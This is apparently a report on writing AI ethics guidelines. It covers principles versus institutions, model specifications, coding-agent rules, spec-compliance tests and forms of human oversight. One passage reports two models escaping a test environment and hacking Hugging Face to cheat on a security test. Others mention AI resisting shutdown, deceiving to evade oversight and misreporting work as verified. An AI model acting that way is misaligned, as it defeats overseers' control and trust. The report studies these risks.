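Other assumptions are about the people who should follow the guideline. Medicine is the usual model for ethics based on principles, and AI guidelines have borrowed much of its vocabulary. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that these principles may not work as well in AI, because AI development lacks four things that medicine has.

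Doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. The interests of companies, users and affected people often diverge, and the developers' main fiduciary duty is to shareholders, so ethical decisions become a competition between interests. Hospitals also have budgets and drug companies also seek profit, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation protects patients from those pressures, while AI had no comparable framework at the time.

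Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association's code dates from 1847 and is now highly detailed. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 was a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 was a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers, by contrast, come from many disciplines and have no shared account of what a good developer does. They may never see the effects of their decisions, and people behave less ethically when they are far from their victims. Often no single person understands the whole system, so it is hard to say who caused a problem.

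Medicine has developed proven methods for turning principles into practice. Ethics committees assess difficult cases, professional bodies publish norms, and hospitals turn these assessments and norms into policies. Doctors at work rarely refer to the principles themselves. In AI, someone has to turn a principle into a general norm and then into a requirement for a particular system, and each step involves a new moral decision. Even if everyone accepts "fairness", that does not justify one particular measure of it. Methods for building values into design exist, but researchers have mostly tried them in universities, where people are more receptive to ethics than in companies.

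Finally, medicine has ways to hold doctors accountable. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, and an injured patient can sue. The main professional bodies in computing, the IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), can at most expel a member, who can usually keep working because the job doesn't require a licence. Mittelstadt recommends licensing developers of high-risk systems. He also wants companies to answer for their business models, so that responsibility for ethics doesn't fall only on individual developers.

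The comparison shows that principles need institutions, but not that principles are useless without them. The history Mittelstadt recounts suggests that principles can change a profession's culture. American medicine was paternalistic in 1847, but doctors are now trained to respect patients' autonomy. However, medicine had professional codes long before its four modern principles appeared in the late 1970s, whereas AI began with principles and had little else to support them.

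In *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap*, Herzog and Blank object to the demand for proven methods. They think ready-made ethical rules, or advice from outside experts, can reduce ethics to another technical task, and they want developers to take part in philosophical reflection. Mittelstadt would partly agree, since he calls ethics a process. But medicine uses both rules and reflection, with policies for ordinary cases and committees for hard ones. A guideline that offered only reflection would give its readers little help with everyday work.

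Accountability has changed most since 2019. The EU published its AI Act less than five years after Mittelstadt judged stronger legal mechanisms unlikely in the near term. The Act does not make developers fiduciaries, and most of its duties for high-risk systems have yet to apply. Professional training has changed less. Ratti notes in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* that AI ethicists now have an association and an occasional summer school, but no standardised training like that in clinical ethics.

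The argument is also much weaker for guidelines like those for accountants, because their readers already have duties to clients that a drafter can build on, and a professional body that can discipline them. A drafter writing for developers in general should assume that Mittelstadt's four gaps remain, and either help to fill them or choose a more modest goal.

### Willing, informed and powerful readers

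Institutions back up a doctor's good character, so patients don't have to rely on it entirely. Most AI guidelines depend much more on the good character of their readers.

Héder assumes that readers are willing to follow a guideline and have the resources to do so, which he admits is very optimistic. The assumption is still useful for testing a text, because a guideline that fails even with those readers is certainly no good. Many developers have moral convictions, though commercial incentives can work against them. Even willing developers need resources because, as Mittelstadt points out, consulting affected people, employing an ethicist and settling disputes over what a principle means all take time and money. If the guideline has no budget and teams skip its tasks whenever a deadline is near, the resources are missing. A drafter can estimate the hours each requirement takes and ask a manager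 to approve them before publication. If the manager refuses, it is better to cut a guideline of 20 requirements to the two that people will carry out.

Many guidelines also assume that people who know a principle will act on it. Informing people is a sensible start, but it is rarely enough. Hagendorff asks whether guidelines affect decisions in AI and answers "No, most often not", and the experiment with the ACM's code found no effect on developers' choices. Mittelstadt cites a more general meta-analysis, which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

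People who try to apply a principle may still do it badly. Alpsancar describes how vague codes let readers choose whichever values suit the case, pick the code that best justifies what they already do, or follow their gut feeling. A quick check is to ask staff for a recent decision that the guideline changed. If they can recite the principles but can't name a decision, they are not acting on what they know. The drafter should then tie each principle to a particular moment, such as buying or releasing a system, and say who must do what then.

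Employees may know what is right and be unable to do it. In one encouraging example, Google did not renew a contract with the Pentagon after staff protests in 2018. But organisers of a later walkout said the company had retaliated against them, and Mittelstadt warns that people who act on principle often suffer serious personal consequences. Ruster (2025) reviewed the literature in *Responsible AI Practices* and identified lack of power to act as one of four common barriers. The others are the belief that technology is neutral, the division of AI work into modules and supply chains, and organisational culture. Ruster found that technical approaches to responsible AI do not address these barriers at every level where they operate.

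Software that measures bias doesn't help an engineer whose manager ignores the result. Before publishing, a drafter can ask whether the person named in each requirement could delay a release or refuse a purchase. If not, the requirement should go to someone who can. Junior staff also need a way to raise objections above their own manager, and protection if they use it. The manager should have to answer the objections in writing.

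### Agreeing on more than words

General words make it easier for committees to agree. They also give people with different backgrounds a shared vocabulary for discussing the same problem, and they leave room for local conditions. Mittelstadt accepts that vagueness can, at best, be useful in these ways.

At worst, a word like "fairness" hides a disagreement. Mittelstadt calls fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", which reasonable people interpret differently because of their political and philosophical beliefs. The difference appears only when someone applies the word. Raphael Max argues that a moral concept is useful only if it is clear what would satisfy or violate it.

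A committee can test whether its members agree on what a guideline means before publishing it. The hospital association could give each member the same five borderline cases and ask for separate answers. In one case, a hospital puts a notice about its software in the waiting room but doesn't mention the software in the letter with the patient's results. If half the members call that transparent and half do not, they agree on the word "transparent" but not on its meaning. They can then choose one meaning, set different requirements for different situations, or publish the disagreement so readers know the question is open. Publishing the disagreement is uncomfortable, but it is better than leaving each hospital to discover the problem alone.

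### A table of premises

A drafter can go through this table before writing and at each revision. No guideline will fully satisfy every assumption, but a failure in any row is a reason to change the text, the goal or the conditions around the project.

| Premise | Sign that it is failing | What the drafter can do |
|---|---|---|
| The technology matters | Nobody can name a decision that it affects | Postpone or drop the guideline |
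| Its effects can be good or bad | The draft lists only benefits or only harms | Consult people with the opposite experience |
| People can control it | Operators cannot stop it, limit it or reverse its results | Require these controls first, or advise against use |
| The authors can foresee its effects | Incidents occur that the text does not cover | Narrow the subject, collect incident reports and revise |
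| There is still time to shape it | Long contracts or dependence have settled the main decisions | Aim at the next open decision and keep alternatives available |
| Readers have good will and resources | There is no budget, and teams skip tasks near deadlines | Get hours approved, or cut requirements |
| People who know a principle act on it | Staff recite it but cannot name a decision it changed | Tie it to a specific decision and a responsible person |
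| Employees have the power to act | Managers override objections without giving reasons | Address whoever controls the budget or release, and protect objectors |
| Agreement on words is agreement on substance | Committee members judge the same case differently | Define the word through cases, or publish the disagreement |
| Institutions support the principles | Readers have no shared duties and answer to nobody | Build on an existing profession or law, or choose a smaller goal |

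## Deciding whether the text addresses people or the AI system

Almost every AI ethics guideline advises avoiding bias, but it is often unclear who should follow this advice. Héder found that it sometimes refers to the developers' conduct, sometimes to the AI system's and sometimes to both, and that in some cases it is too hard to tell. Developers who have no prejudice themselves can still build a biased system, because the data may reflect past discrimination.

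IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* switches from addressing people to addressing AI systems within a single principle. Creators of autonomous systems must adopt human well-being as "a primary success criterion for development", but in the recommendation that follows, the systems "should prioritize human well-being". Few systems in 2019 could follow such an instruction, so an engineer has to guess which employee it is for.

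Héder attributes the confusion about whether guidelines address people or AI systems to the nature of AI. Codes of ethics guide persons, and AI developers are building something that resembles a person in a limited sense, so writing a code for it seems natural. He also speculates that self-driving cars and robot vacuum cleaners may have made people readier to treat machines as actors.

### Double indirection, step by step

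An inspector could compare the boiler law directly with a boiler. Héder argues that later technologies changed too fast for this, so regulators began to instruct the developers instead. Double indirection adds the AI system as a further step. The association of 40 hospitals would meet the problem if it wrote a rule for software that sorts scans by urgency:

1. The committee writes that the software must avoid bias.
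2. A developer has to decide what this means. She takes it to mean that the software should miss urgent cases equally often in men and women, and trains it until it does.
3. The software applies the patterns it has learned to new patients. In a poor district with older scanners, it misses more urgent cases than elsewhere.

Nobody disobeyed the rule. The committee hadn't thought of scanners, and the developer chose a reasonable interpretation.

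Héder suggests that this remoteness is perhaps why guidelines tend to be "abstract to the point of ineffectiveness". It is probably only part of the reason, since committees also choose general words in order to agree. Remoteness doesn't always prevent a text from being specific. For example, the association could require that the share of missed urgent cases differ by no more than two percentage points between hospitals, without knowing how the developer will achieve it. Being specific from a distance is harder when the system has open-ended tasks, because no committee can set a numerical limit for everything a chatbot might write.

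### How a text can reach the model itself

Developers of chatbots and other systems built on language models now have a more direct method. They can write a model specification, a document that sets out how their AI model should behave. Some companies call theirs a constitution or a code of conduct. Because language models can process ordinary sentences, the text can influence the model in two ways.

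The simpler way is to instruct the model. The developer places the text in front of the user's request, and the model processes both together. A new rule takes effect at once, and anyone with access can change it in minutes. But the model may also follow contrary instructions in the web pages and documents it processes.

The other way is to train the model on the text. Anthropic described one method, constitutional AI, in 2022. The model answers a request, criticises its answer in light of a written principle and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principle better. The developers use these choices to train a scoring model, then reward the original model for answers that score well. After enough training, the model tends to behave as the text describes even when the text is not in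 its prompt. OpenAI has also trained models to recall the relevant rules and reason about them before answering.

Both methods shorten Héder's chain, since the authors' own words now shape the system's behaviour. Much of the work of interpreting those words passes from the developer to the model, which has to apply a term like "harmful" to millions of requests. Developers still choose the training examples and decide when the results are good enough. If the model misinterprets a rule, it can repeat the mistake everywhere, but the developer can also correct it for everyone at once.

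This helps with the scan-sorting software only if it is built on a model that takes instructions in words. Otherwise, a rule about the software is a rule for its developer or buyer, and the guideline should specify which.

### Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI compared

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on September 14, 2026. The draft is 37 pages long, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026), and Microsoft opened it to six weeks of public consultation. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company was not yet using the draft in training. Microsoft planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year and use it for models from 2027.

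The table compares the draft with Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 and the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec.

| | Microsoft's draft | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Microsoft's in-house MAI models | Anthropic's Claude models, for which the company mainly wrote it | OpenAI's models, though staff and the public also use it as a reference |
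| Firmness | Red lines that no user or operator can override; every violation counts as a failure | Seven absolute prohibitions; otherwise mostly judgement, with reasons and an order of priorities | Some rules that nobody can override, and others that developers or users can change |
| Stated purpose | People keep meaningful control over AI | A model that is safe, ethical and helpful | Models that are useful, do no serious harm and don't expose OpenAI to legal or reputational damage |

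Microsoft's draft has the narrowest purpose. Its guiding idea is that "people matter more than AI", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026). Microsoft AI's earlier *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* described the company's goal as very capable AI that tends to focus on particular domains and works within limits, rather than an unbounded, highly autonomous system.

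The rules follow from this purpose. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, lists bans on helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, on deceiving people to escape oversight, and on resisting correction or shutdown by authorised people. A model must keep its reasoning visible and may not expand the goals an operator gives it. Any AI systems it delegates work to must operate under limits at least as strict. The code treats any violation as a failure, even if the model completes its task. According to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), this rule responds to the worry that AI can go to dangerous lengths to complete a task.

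Anthropic relies more on judgement. Its constitution explains most of its demands so that the model can work out what to do in unforeseen cases. It also gives high priority to human oversight, but it lets the model object openly or decline to take part in what it considers wrong. OpenAI's document mainly sets out whose instructions take priority when they conflict. All three companies combine fixed rules with some room for adjustment, so they differ in degree.

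Firm rules are easier to test, and users have a harder time arguing a model out of them. But they can forbid too much. As Gibson describes it, Microsoft's draft bans all exploit code, which is code that takes advantage of a security flaw. A hospital's security staff may need such code to test their systems. A model that uses judgement could make an exception for them, but it could also make one for a criminal with a convincing story. Outsiders would also find it harder to show that such a model had broken its constitution.

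Model specifications are often more detailed than older guidelines such as Microsoft's 2019 principles. The IEEE's document was very long but still didn't make clear whom it was addressing, so length is little evidence of clarity. However, a tester can check specific behavior, such as whether a model resists shutdown.

### What developers tell their coding agents

Programmers write rules for AI models too, as do the companies that train them. Many programmers use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software with some independence, and give them standing instructions in configuration files. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) examined 40,079 of these files from 8,893 public software projects on GitHub. Two language models compared each section of each file with Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles. A file counted as ethics-related if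 either model found a relevant statement, and the researchers checked the method by hand on 1,055 files.

They found such statements in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the repositories. Accountability was the most common principle, in 20.6% of files, followed by transparency, privacy and reliability. Fairness appeared in 5.6%, and the well-being of people, society and the environment in only 0.6%.

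These figures probably overstate how much developers think about ethics, because the researchers classified statements by content, not motive. A rule to keep passwords out of published code counts as privacy protection, although any careful programmer would want it anyway. A safer conclusion is that two in five files contain a rule that overlaps with an ethical principle.

The rules are much more concrete than those in most guidelines. One project limits an agent to ten proposed changes a day per operator so that human reviewers can keep up. Another forbids the agent to call its work verified when it has only compiled the code. This is some evidence for Héder's suggestion about distance, since people who write directly for the system, about a task they know well, can be specific. They may also find it easier to be specific because they are writing for one project and don't need a large committee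 to agree.

But the rules protect a much narrower group of people. In a closer analysis of 702 samples, 57% named developers, the maintainers who run a project or members of its community, and only 20% named end users or society. Society and the environment came up least. The fairness rules were mostly about translating text and making software accessible to people with disabilities. None of the 93 fairness files analysed dealt with discrimination or bias, which almost every ethics guideline covers. This is partly because the files are meant to guide work inside a project. Still, a company that relied on its programmers to turn principles into instructions could easily lose the principles that protect outsiders.

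Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents obey the instructions. They warn that written instructions don't guarantee compliance, and recommend adding technical restrictions, such as a setting that stops an agent from opening files that contain passwords even if it ignores the instructions. Only 1.4% of the ethics-related files were types that can impose such restrictions, though the method may have missed restrictions that developers wrote as code.

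### Whether models follow their specifications

*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how models should behave, drawn from texts the developers publish. Software generated prompts to test each statement, collected the models' answers and had another model judge whether they complied. In the central test, the judge came from the same developer as the model being tested. The researchers reasoned that a company's model should at least follow the company's rules as judged by another of its models. Even so, they found gaps in compliance of up to 20% across providers.

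A good score on this test would not prove that a model behaves well, because a model and a judge from the same company may share a misunderstanding. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But small failure rates still matter, because a model that breaks a rule in 1% of conversations does so in 10,000 out of every million.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, looked for weaknesses in the specifications themselves. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a model to choose between two legitimate values and gave them to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The answers diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases. They also compared five OpenAI models with OpenAI's specification. Cases in which all five violated it were 5 to 13 times as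 common where the models disagreed strongly. Disagreement between models is therefore a useful sign that a rule is unclear or conflicts with another.

These results show that old problems with guidelines, such as vague terms, persist when the reader is a machine. When Zhang and colleagues had three leading models judge whether answers complied with the specification, the models agreed only moderately. Microsoft will face the same difficulty with "malicious" deepfakes, because a model has to distinguish them from satire.

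Rules still conflict with each other. Under OpenAI's specification, models should assume that users mean well, which is hard to reconcile with preventing harm when someone asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, because the answer could be used to avoid an accident or to poison someone. An order of authority settles whether the company's or the user's instructions take priority, but not which of the company's own rules should.

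Authors also can't foresee every case. Microsoft's rule about delegating work to other AI systems would have meant little to most readers in 2019, and the next version of the code will probably need rules nobody has thought of yet. A company can revise a specification and retrain its models fairly quickly, but only after it notices that a rule is missing.

An AI system may behave badly even when its published specification is clear. OpenAI's specification had been public for two years when two of the company's models escaped from a closed test environment in July 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code. According to Hürriyet Daily News, they did it to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Drafters should therefore plan for violations, for example by limiting what the system can reach.

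### Duties that only people can carry out

Some rules have to address people, however capable the model becomes. A model can refuse a request, but it can't decide whether its developer builds it or sells it to a police force. It also can't set the budget for safety tests or compensate someone it has harmed.

Many rules for models also depend on what people do. Microsoft's models can accept shutdown by "authorised people" only if the company decides who those people are, builds a way to shut the models down and checks that it works. A company that publishes a detailed code for its models but says little about its own decisions leaves out the more important information.

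Microsoft does have separate texts for people. Its Responsible AI Standard sets internal requirements and, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, now has separate chapters for developers and deployers of AI. Microsoft also requires all customers of its enterprise AI services to follow its Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct. So two Microsoft documents are called codes of conduct, one for customers and one for models, and readers can't tell from the title alone which is which. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, avoids this problem by saying that its code sets a standard for its members in particular and is a basis for action when someone violates it.

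Naming a person is not enough if that person has no real control. Of the 95 configuration files that Gao and colleagues analysed for accountability, 57 required a human to approve the agent's actions beforehand, while only 15 called for a review of the results. A programmer who approves dozens of actions an hour is unlikely to read them all. Gao and colleagues cite the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a system they could barely influence.

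The hospital association can avoid most of this confusion by splitting each principle according to who has to act. For a chatbot that answers patients' questions, "avoid bias" could become these four rules:

| Addressee | Rule |
|---|---|
| Hospital management | Decide whether to offer the chatbot at all, and keep a telephone line for patients it serves badly |
| Developer | Before each release, compare the chatbot's error rates in every language that at least 5% of patients speak, and give the hospitals the results |
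| Patient services staff | Review 50 conversations a month, and suspend the chatbot if its advice is worse for one group |
| The chatbot | Give the same advice for the same symptoms, whatever the patient's name or spelling |

The last rule belongs in the chatbot's instructions or training, and the other three belong in the guideline. If the chatbot breaks its rule, the developer should have to explain why the tests missed it, and the staff should be allowed to switch the chatbot off without asking the developer.

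## Deciding what belongs in a guideline about AI

A rule can have a clear addressee and still have little to do with AI. "Test the product before you sell it" is good advice for makers of chatbots, cars and toasters. Héder found that AI ethics guidelines contain a lot of advice like this, and suggested the water boiler test as a simple way to detect it.

### The water boiler test

The test is to replace "AI" with "water boiler" and ask whether the sentence still holds. Héder tried it on sentences from three guidelines, and they all hold for boilers too. The EU's expert group wrote that AI systems "should neither cause nor exacerbate harm". The OECD wants them to be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle", and the IEEE wants evidence that they work and suit their purpose.

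Héder first says that sentences that still hold for a boiler fail the test, but on the next page he describes such sentences as passing it. His first usage is more natural, because these sentences are not specific to AI.

A sentence can pass without being specific to AI. Google's promise to apply its privacy principles to its AI technologies passes, since boilers don't collect personal data, but it would suit any information system. A drafter therefore needs two substitutions:

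1. Split the text into sentences that each make one demand.
2. Replace "AI" with "water boiler". If the sentence is still a sensible demand, the rule applies to any technology.
3. If it isn't, replace "AI" with "information system". If the sentence holds now, the rule applies to computing in general.
4. Treat whatever remains as specific to AI.

Héder sorts the rules into three groups. Rules for any technology include the examples above and even more generic advice, such as to obey the law and train operators. Rules for any information system mostly concern data and privacy, and the law in most countries already required them. The third group, rules specific to AI, contains only human oversight and transparency.

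He singles out these two because of what sets AI apart. AI systems make decisions autonomously, so people have to work out how much control to keep. Many also learn from data instead of following a programmer's rules, which can make them opaque from the start. Other complex machines can become opaque too, but usually because the documentation is poor or the people who understood them have left.

Strictly speaking, human oversight fails the test, since people should be able to oversee a boiler too. Héder concedes this but argues that AI's autonomy deserves special attention. This is a difference of degree, and other familiar duties might deserve special attention for the same reason.

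### Australia's eight principles

The eight principles in the Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) are short enough to test in full. The government published simpler guidance for industry in October 2025, but the APS Academy's *AI Ethics Principles*, a training page for public servants, still listed the eight as suitable for all staff in July 2026. Héder did not examine the Australian principles, so this report applies his test to them in the table. Accountability has two rows because it contains two separate requirements.

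| Principle | Holds for a water boiler? | Holds for other information systems? | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being: benefit people, society and the environment | Yes | Yes | Any technology |
| Human-centred values: respect rights, diversity and autonomy | No, a boiler doesn't deal with people in this way | Yes, for example a police database | Information systems |
| Fairness: be accessible and don't discriminate unfairly | No, a boiler doesn't judge people | Yes, for example a loan program with fixed rules | Information systems |
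| Privacy and security of data | No, a boiler holds no personal data | Yes | Information systems |
| Reliability and safety: work as intended | Yes | Yes | Any technology |
| Transparency: let people know when AI affects them or is dealing with them | No | Only partly, since nobody mistakes a booking form for a person | AI |
| Contestability: let people challenge the use or outcomes | Yes, neighbours can complain about the smoke | Yes | Any technology |
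| Accountability: identify who answers for the outcomes | Yes | Yes | Any technology |
| Accountability: enable human oversight | Only in a weak sense, since a boiler makes few decisions | Only in a weak sense | AI |

Of the nine demands, four apply to any technology, three to any information system and two specifically to AI. Some of these classifications are debatable. If "outcomes" means decisions, contestability belongs in the information systems group, and a strict reader would move human oversight to the first group. Either way, most of the document isn't specific to AI. The two AI-specific demands are the same ones Héder found because the table follows his lenient treatment of oversight.

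The newer document, the National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), has six practices. Four also apply to other technologies, such as boilers: decide who is accountable, plan for impacts, manage risks, and test and monitor. The other two are to tell people about the use of AI and to maintain human control. The Centre describes its practices as specific to AI, which is more reasonable than the headings suggest because the text under them often explains what AI changes.

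### What the test misses

AI can make a familiar duty much harder to fulfil. Every manufacturer should test its products, but an AI system that worked last month may give different answers after further training, and nobody can test a general-purpose system for every possible use. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre also points out that a biased hiring system could reject hundreds of qualified applicants before anyone notices. "Test your system" fails the water boiler test, but "repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model" is advice that a boiler maker wouldn't need. A drafter should therefore apply the water boiler test to the detailed instructions as well as the principle.

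A sentence can also still hold after the substitution but mean something different. "Boilers should be fair" could mean that the price is fair or that a landlord heats every flat equally. "AI should be fair" usually concerns how a system treats different groups of people, and even then, measures of fairness can conflict. Likewise, "unsafe" can mean that a boiler might explode or that a chatbot might give someone dangerous medical advice. Before crossing out a sentence, a drafter should write down an example of breaking the rule for each technology. If the examples have nothing in common, the sentence needs rewriting.

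The result of the substitution also depends on wording. "Check your data for errors" applies to any database, but adding "training" before "data" makes the same advice seem specific to AI. The boiler is also an extreme comparison. A hospital would learn more by substituting "X-ray machine", since existing rules for medical equipment may already cover much of what it wants to say.

A rule that fails the test can still be useful. Héder accepts that readers may want all their guidance in one place, but he finds guidelines that try to provide this oddly incomplete, because they omit ordinary requirements such as proper documentation of source code.

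### Whether to cite general rules or restate them

Restating a law in a guideline is risky because the paraphrase may be inaccurate, or become inaccurate when the law changes. Readers may also think that a legal duty is optional because they found it in a voluntary document. But citing the law without explaining it is little help to a small clinic without a lawyer.

The National Artificial Intelligence Centre offers a good compromise in the longer version of its guidance, which includes a table matching harms from AI with existing Australian laws. For example, biased output may breach anti-discrimination law, and misleading output may breach consumer law. The table lists only laws that "may apply", so readers still need advice on difficult cases, but they know which laws to ask about. The Centre also tells organisations to keep their existing data, privacy and cybersecurity frameworks and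 update them for AI.

A drafter can usually cite the law or standard, explain in a sentence what it requires, and then add what is different when AI is involved. The association of 40 hospitals could cite the privacy law for patient records and add that staff must not paste records into a chatbot whose supplier keeps the text. If there is nothing to add, the citation is enough. Stating a rule in full makes sense if no law or standard contains it, or if readers need it in front of them while they work.

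### Levels of human oversight

The EU's 2019 guidelines name three forms of oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) explains that human-in-command means people keep final authority even when the system acts autonomously. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a similar category, "over the loop", and describes how each form tends to weaken. The table applies these forms to the hospitals' software for sorting scans by urgency.

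| Form | What people do | Example | How it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approve each decision | A radiologist confirms every scan's place in the queue | Under time pressure, people approve without looking |
| On the loop | Watch the system and intervene | A radiologist moves scans that seem misplaced | Attention fades when little goes wrong |
| In command, or over the loop | Set the goals and review overall results | The head of department checks missed urgent cases monthly and can withdraw the software | People discover harm to individual patients late |

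*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) draws on Baum and Laux's distinction between two different roles, being in the loop and being on the loop. Someone in the loop is a necessary part of the process, which produces nothing without them. Someone on the loop stands outside the process and can correct it, and only this role counts as oversight in Baum and Laux's sense. A radiologist who confirms every scan may therefore need an overseer as well.

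"Keep a human in the loop" is a poor requirement because a person's presence doesn't guarantee better results. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them did bring gains where the AI was not better than the people. These studies measured decisions, so they don't show whether a person could stop a rare disaster. But they are a good reason not to assume that adding a reviewer makes a system more accurate. In a 2020 study cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

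Oversight is especially difficult with AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve one action after another stop paying attention. It also argues that people who rely on automation lose the skills they need to notice its mistakes. Much of the paper's evidence comes from older kinds of automation and users' own reports, so it is uncertain how quickly this happens with agents.

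Many organisations will probably move away from having people approve every AI output. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described human-in-the-loop as the current default, and many expected a shift to human-on-the-loop. A guideline should specify what evidence would justify this shift. Otherwise, an organisation may relax oversight merely because nothing has gone wrong yet or because nobody has noticed a failure.

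In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Overseers who can't recognise a problem or act on it give the organisation only an illusion of control. Gaube and colleagues also recommend several layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist could correct individual reports, a developer could look for declining accuracy across many scans, and a compliance officer could order retraining.

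Their paper also builds on decades of research on automation in aviation, nuclear power and industry, so Héder's claim that guidance on oversight "cannot be imported" from other engineering fields is too strong. AI does raise new problems, but a drafter can borrow a good deal from research on pilots.

For the scan-sorting software, the hospitals could require a radiologist to judge a random sample of scans before seeing the software's ranking. This would keep the radiologist in practice and prevent the software from influencing those judgments. The hospitals could also limit how many scans one person may review in an hour and specify who can switch the software off.

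### Transparency that people can use

A developer can release a lot of information without helping anyone understand a system, which Héder calls pretend transparency. In his example, a company publishes so much code and configuration that no outsider can learn anything useful from it, then says it has released everything.

Short explanations can mislead too. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (2025) describes research in which mock jurors who saw a label such as "high risk" greatly overestimated the probability it stood for. The label is easy to read, but it would be more transparent to tell a judge how many out of 100 similar defendants went on to commit another offence.

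Héder wants transparency to include intelligibility, but he sees problems in deciding who has to understand the system and in measuring whether they do. The Australian Government addresses the first problem by listing what different people need. Users need to know what a system is doing and why, while its creators need to know its processes and input data. The list also includes accident investigators, regulators and courts. A guideline can go further and specify a document for each group, such as a one-page letter for patients and a technical file for investigators.

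Understanding is harder to measure, but the hospitals could test it roughly by showing their letter to 20 patients and asking them whether software helped to read the scan, whether a doctor checked it and how to request another opinion. If six patients can't answer, the letter isn't transparent to them, however much information it contains.

### The double-standard objection

People are often opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics demand more transparency from AI than human decision-makers can provide. A loan officer may decide in the first few seconds because an applicant is well dressed, then sincerely give a different reason. We can't check that reason by inspecting the officer's brain, and we don't usually ask for such a check.

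Zerilli and colleagues object to a 2018 report by a House of Lords committee, which found it unacceptable to use AI with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation". The committee was willing to give up some accuracy for more transparent systems in areas such as medicine and law. Zerilli and colleagues fear that this would keep the best systems out of the fields that could gain most from them.

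They still support a right to explanation, but think the explanation should resemble the reasons people give each other. If Mary stays home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, describing her neurons would not explain her choice better. A rejected loan applicant likewise needs to know which factors decided the outcome, and would learn little from a list of the model's numerical settings.

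Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that such reasons are sometimes not enough. They discuss the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. We could say that the control system pushed the nose down because it "believed" the plane was climbing. But to fix the design, engineers need to know that it relied heavily on one sensor, which had failed. People can inspect and redesign an algorithm more easily than a brain, and they are more responsible for how it works. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that a higher standard should be the default for AI, though other considerations can override it.

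Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, denies that there is a double standard. People are opaque in fairly stable and similar ways, and we have long experience of this. AI systems differ widely and change quickly, so they may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. This is a good argument for caution with unfamiliar systems, but it doesn't apply equally to all AI. A narrow program that has sorted scans for years without changing may be more predictable than a group of tired radiologists.

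Héder accepts that this is a double standard but welcomes it. We put up with human opacity because we have no choice, and we would often benefit from more insight into people's decisions. With AI we face fewer limits, so we may demand more. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* gives this view some support by arguing that demanding transparency from AI can make the whole justice system more transparent.

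His reply answers the charge of unfairness better than the worry about accuracy. Suppose an explainable program misses six of every 100 urgent scans, while an opaque one misses three. Strictly requiring explainability would then delay treatment for three more patients in every 100 urgent cases. Héder warns that overly demanding transparency requirements can hinder AI, but he doesn't say how much accuracy is worth giving up. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre recommends explainable systems "wherever possible", which leaves the same question open.

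The dispute is easier to settle for a particular purpose than for AI in general. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) suggests asking for "justification to an extent" rather than full transparency, so that people who use an AI system can explain their own decisions. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, also says that explanations in terms of reasons will often be enough, and considers when deeper ones are necessary. A guideline could require that patients get reasons they can understand and that accident investigators get access to the system's design. If the more explainable system is less accurate, a hospital should publish the difference in accuracy and explain its choice.

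### Well-being and the label "AI"

The IEEE demands that creators of AI make human well-being a primary criterion of success. The same demand would also make sense for boiler manufacturers, but nobody makes it of them, and they may pursue profit as long as they obey the law. Héder asks why AI developers should be different. He sees a profound change in what society expects of innovators, and doubts that a company could turn well-being into an exact framework for its work.

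Some AI products can affect well-being more directly than most other products. A chatbot that talks to a lonely person every day, for example, can influence that person's mood and friendships. This is a reason to regulate any product with such effects, whether or not it uses AI, and it hardly applies to software that predicts when a boiler needs repair. A drafter should name the effect on well-being that matters, such as dependence on a chatbot, and limit the requirement to products that could cause it.

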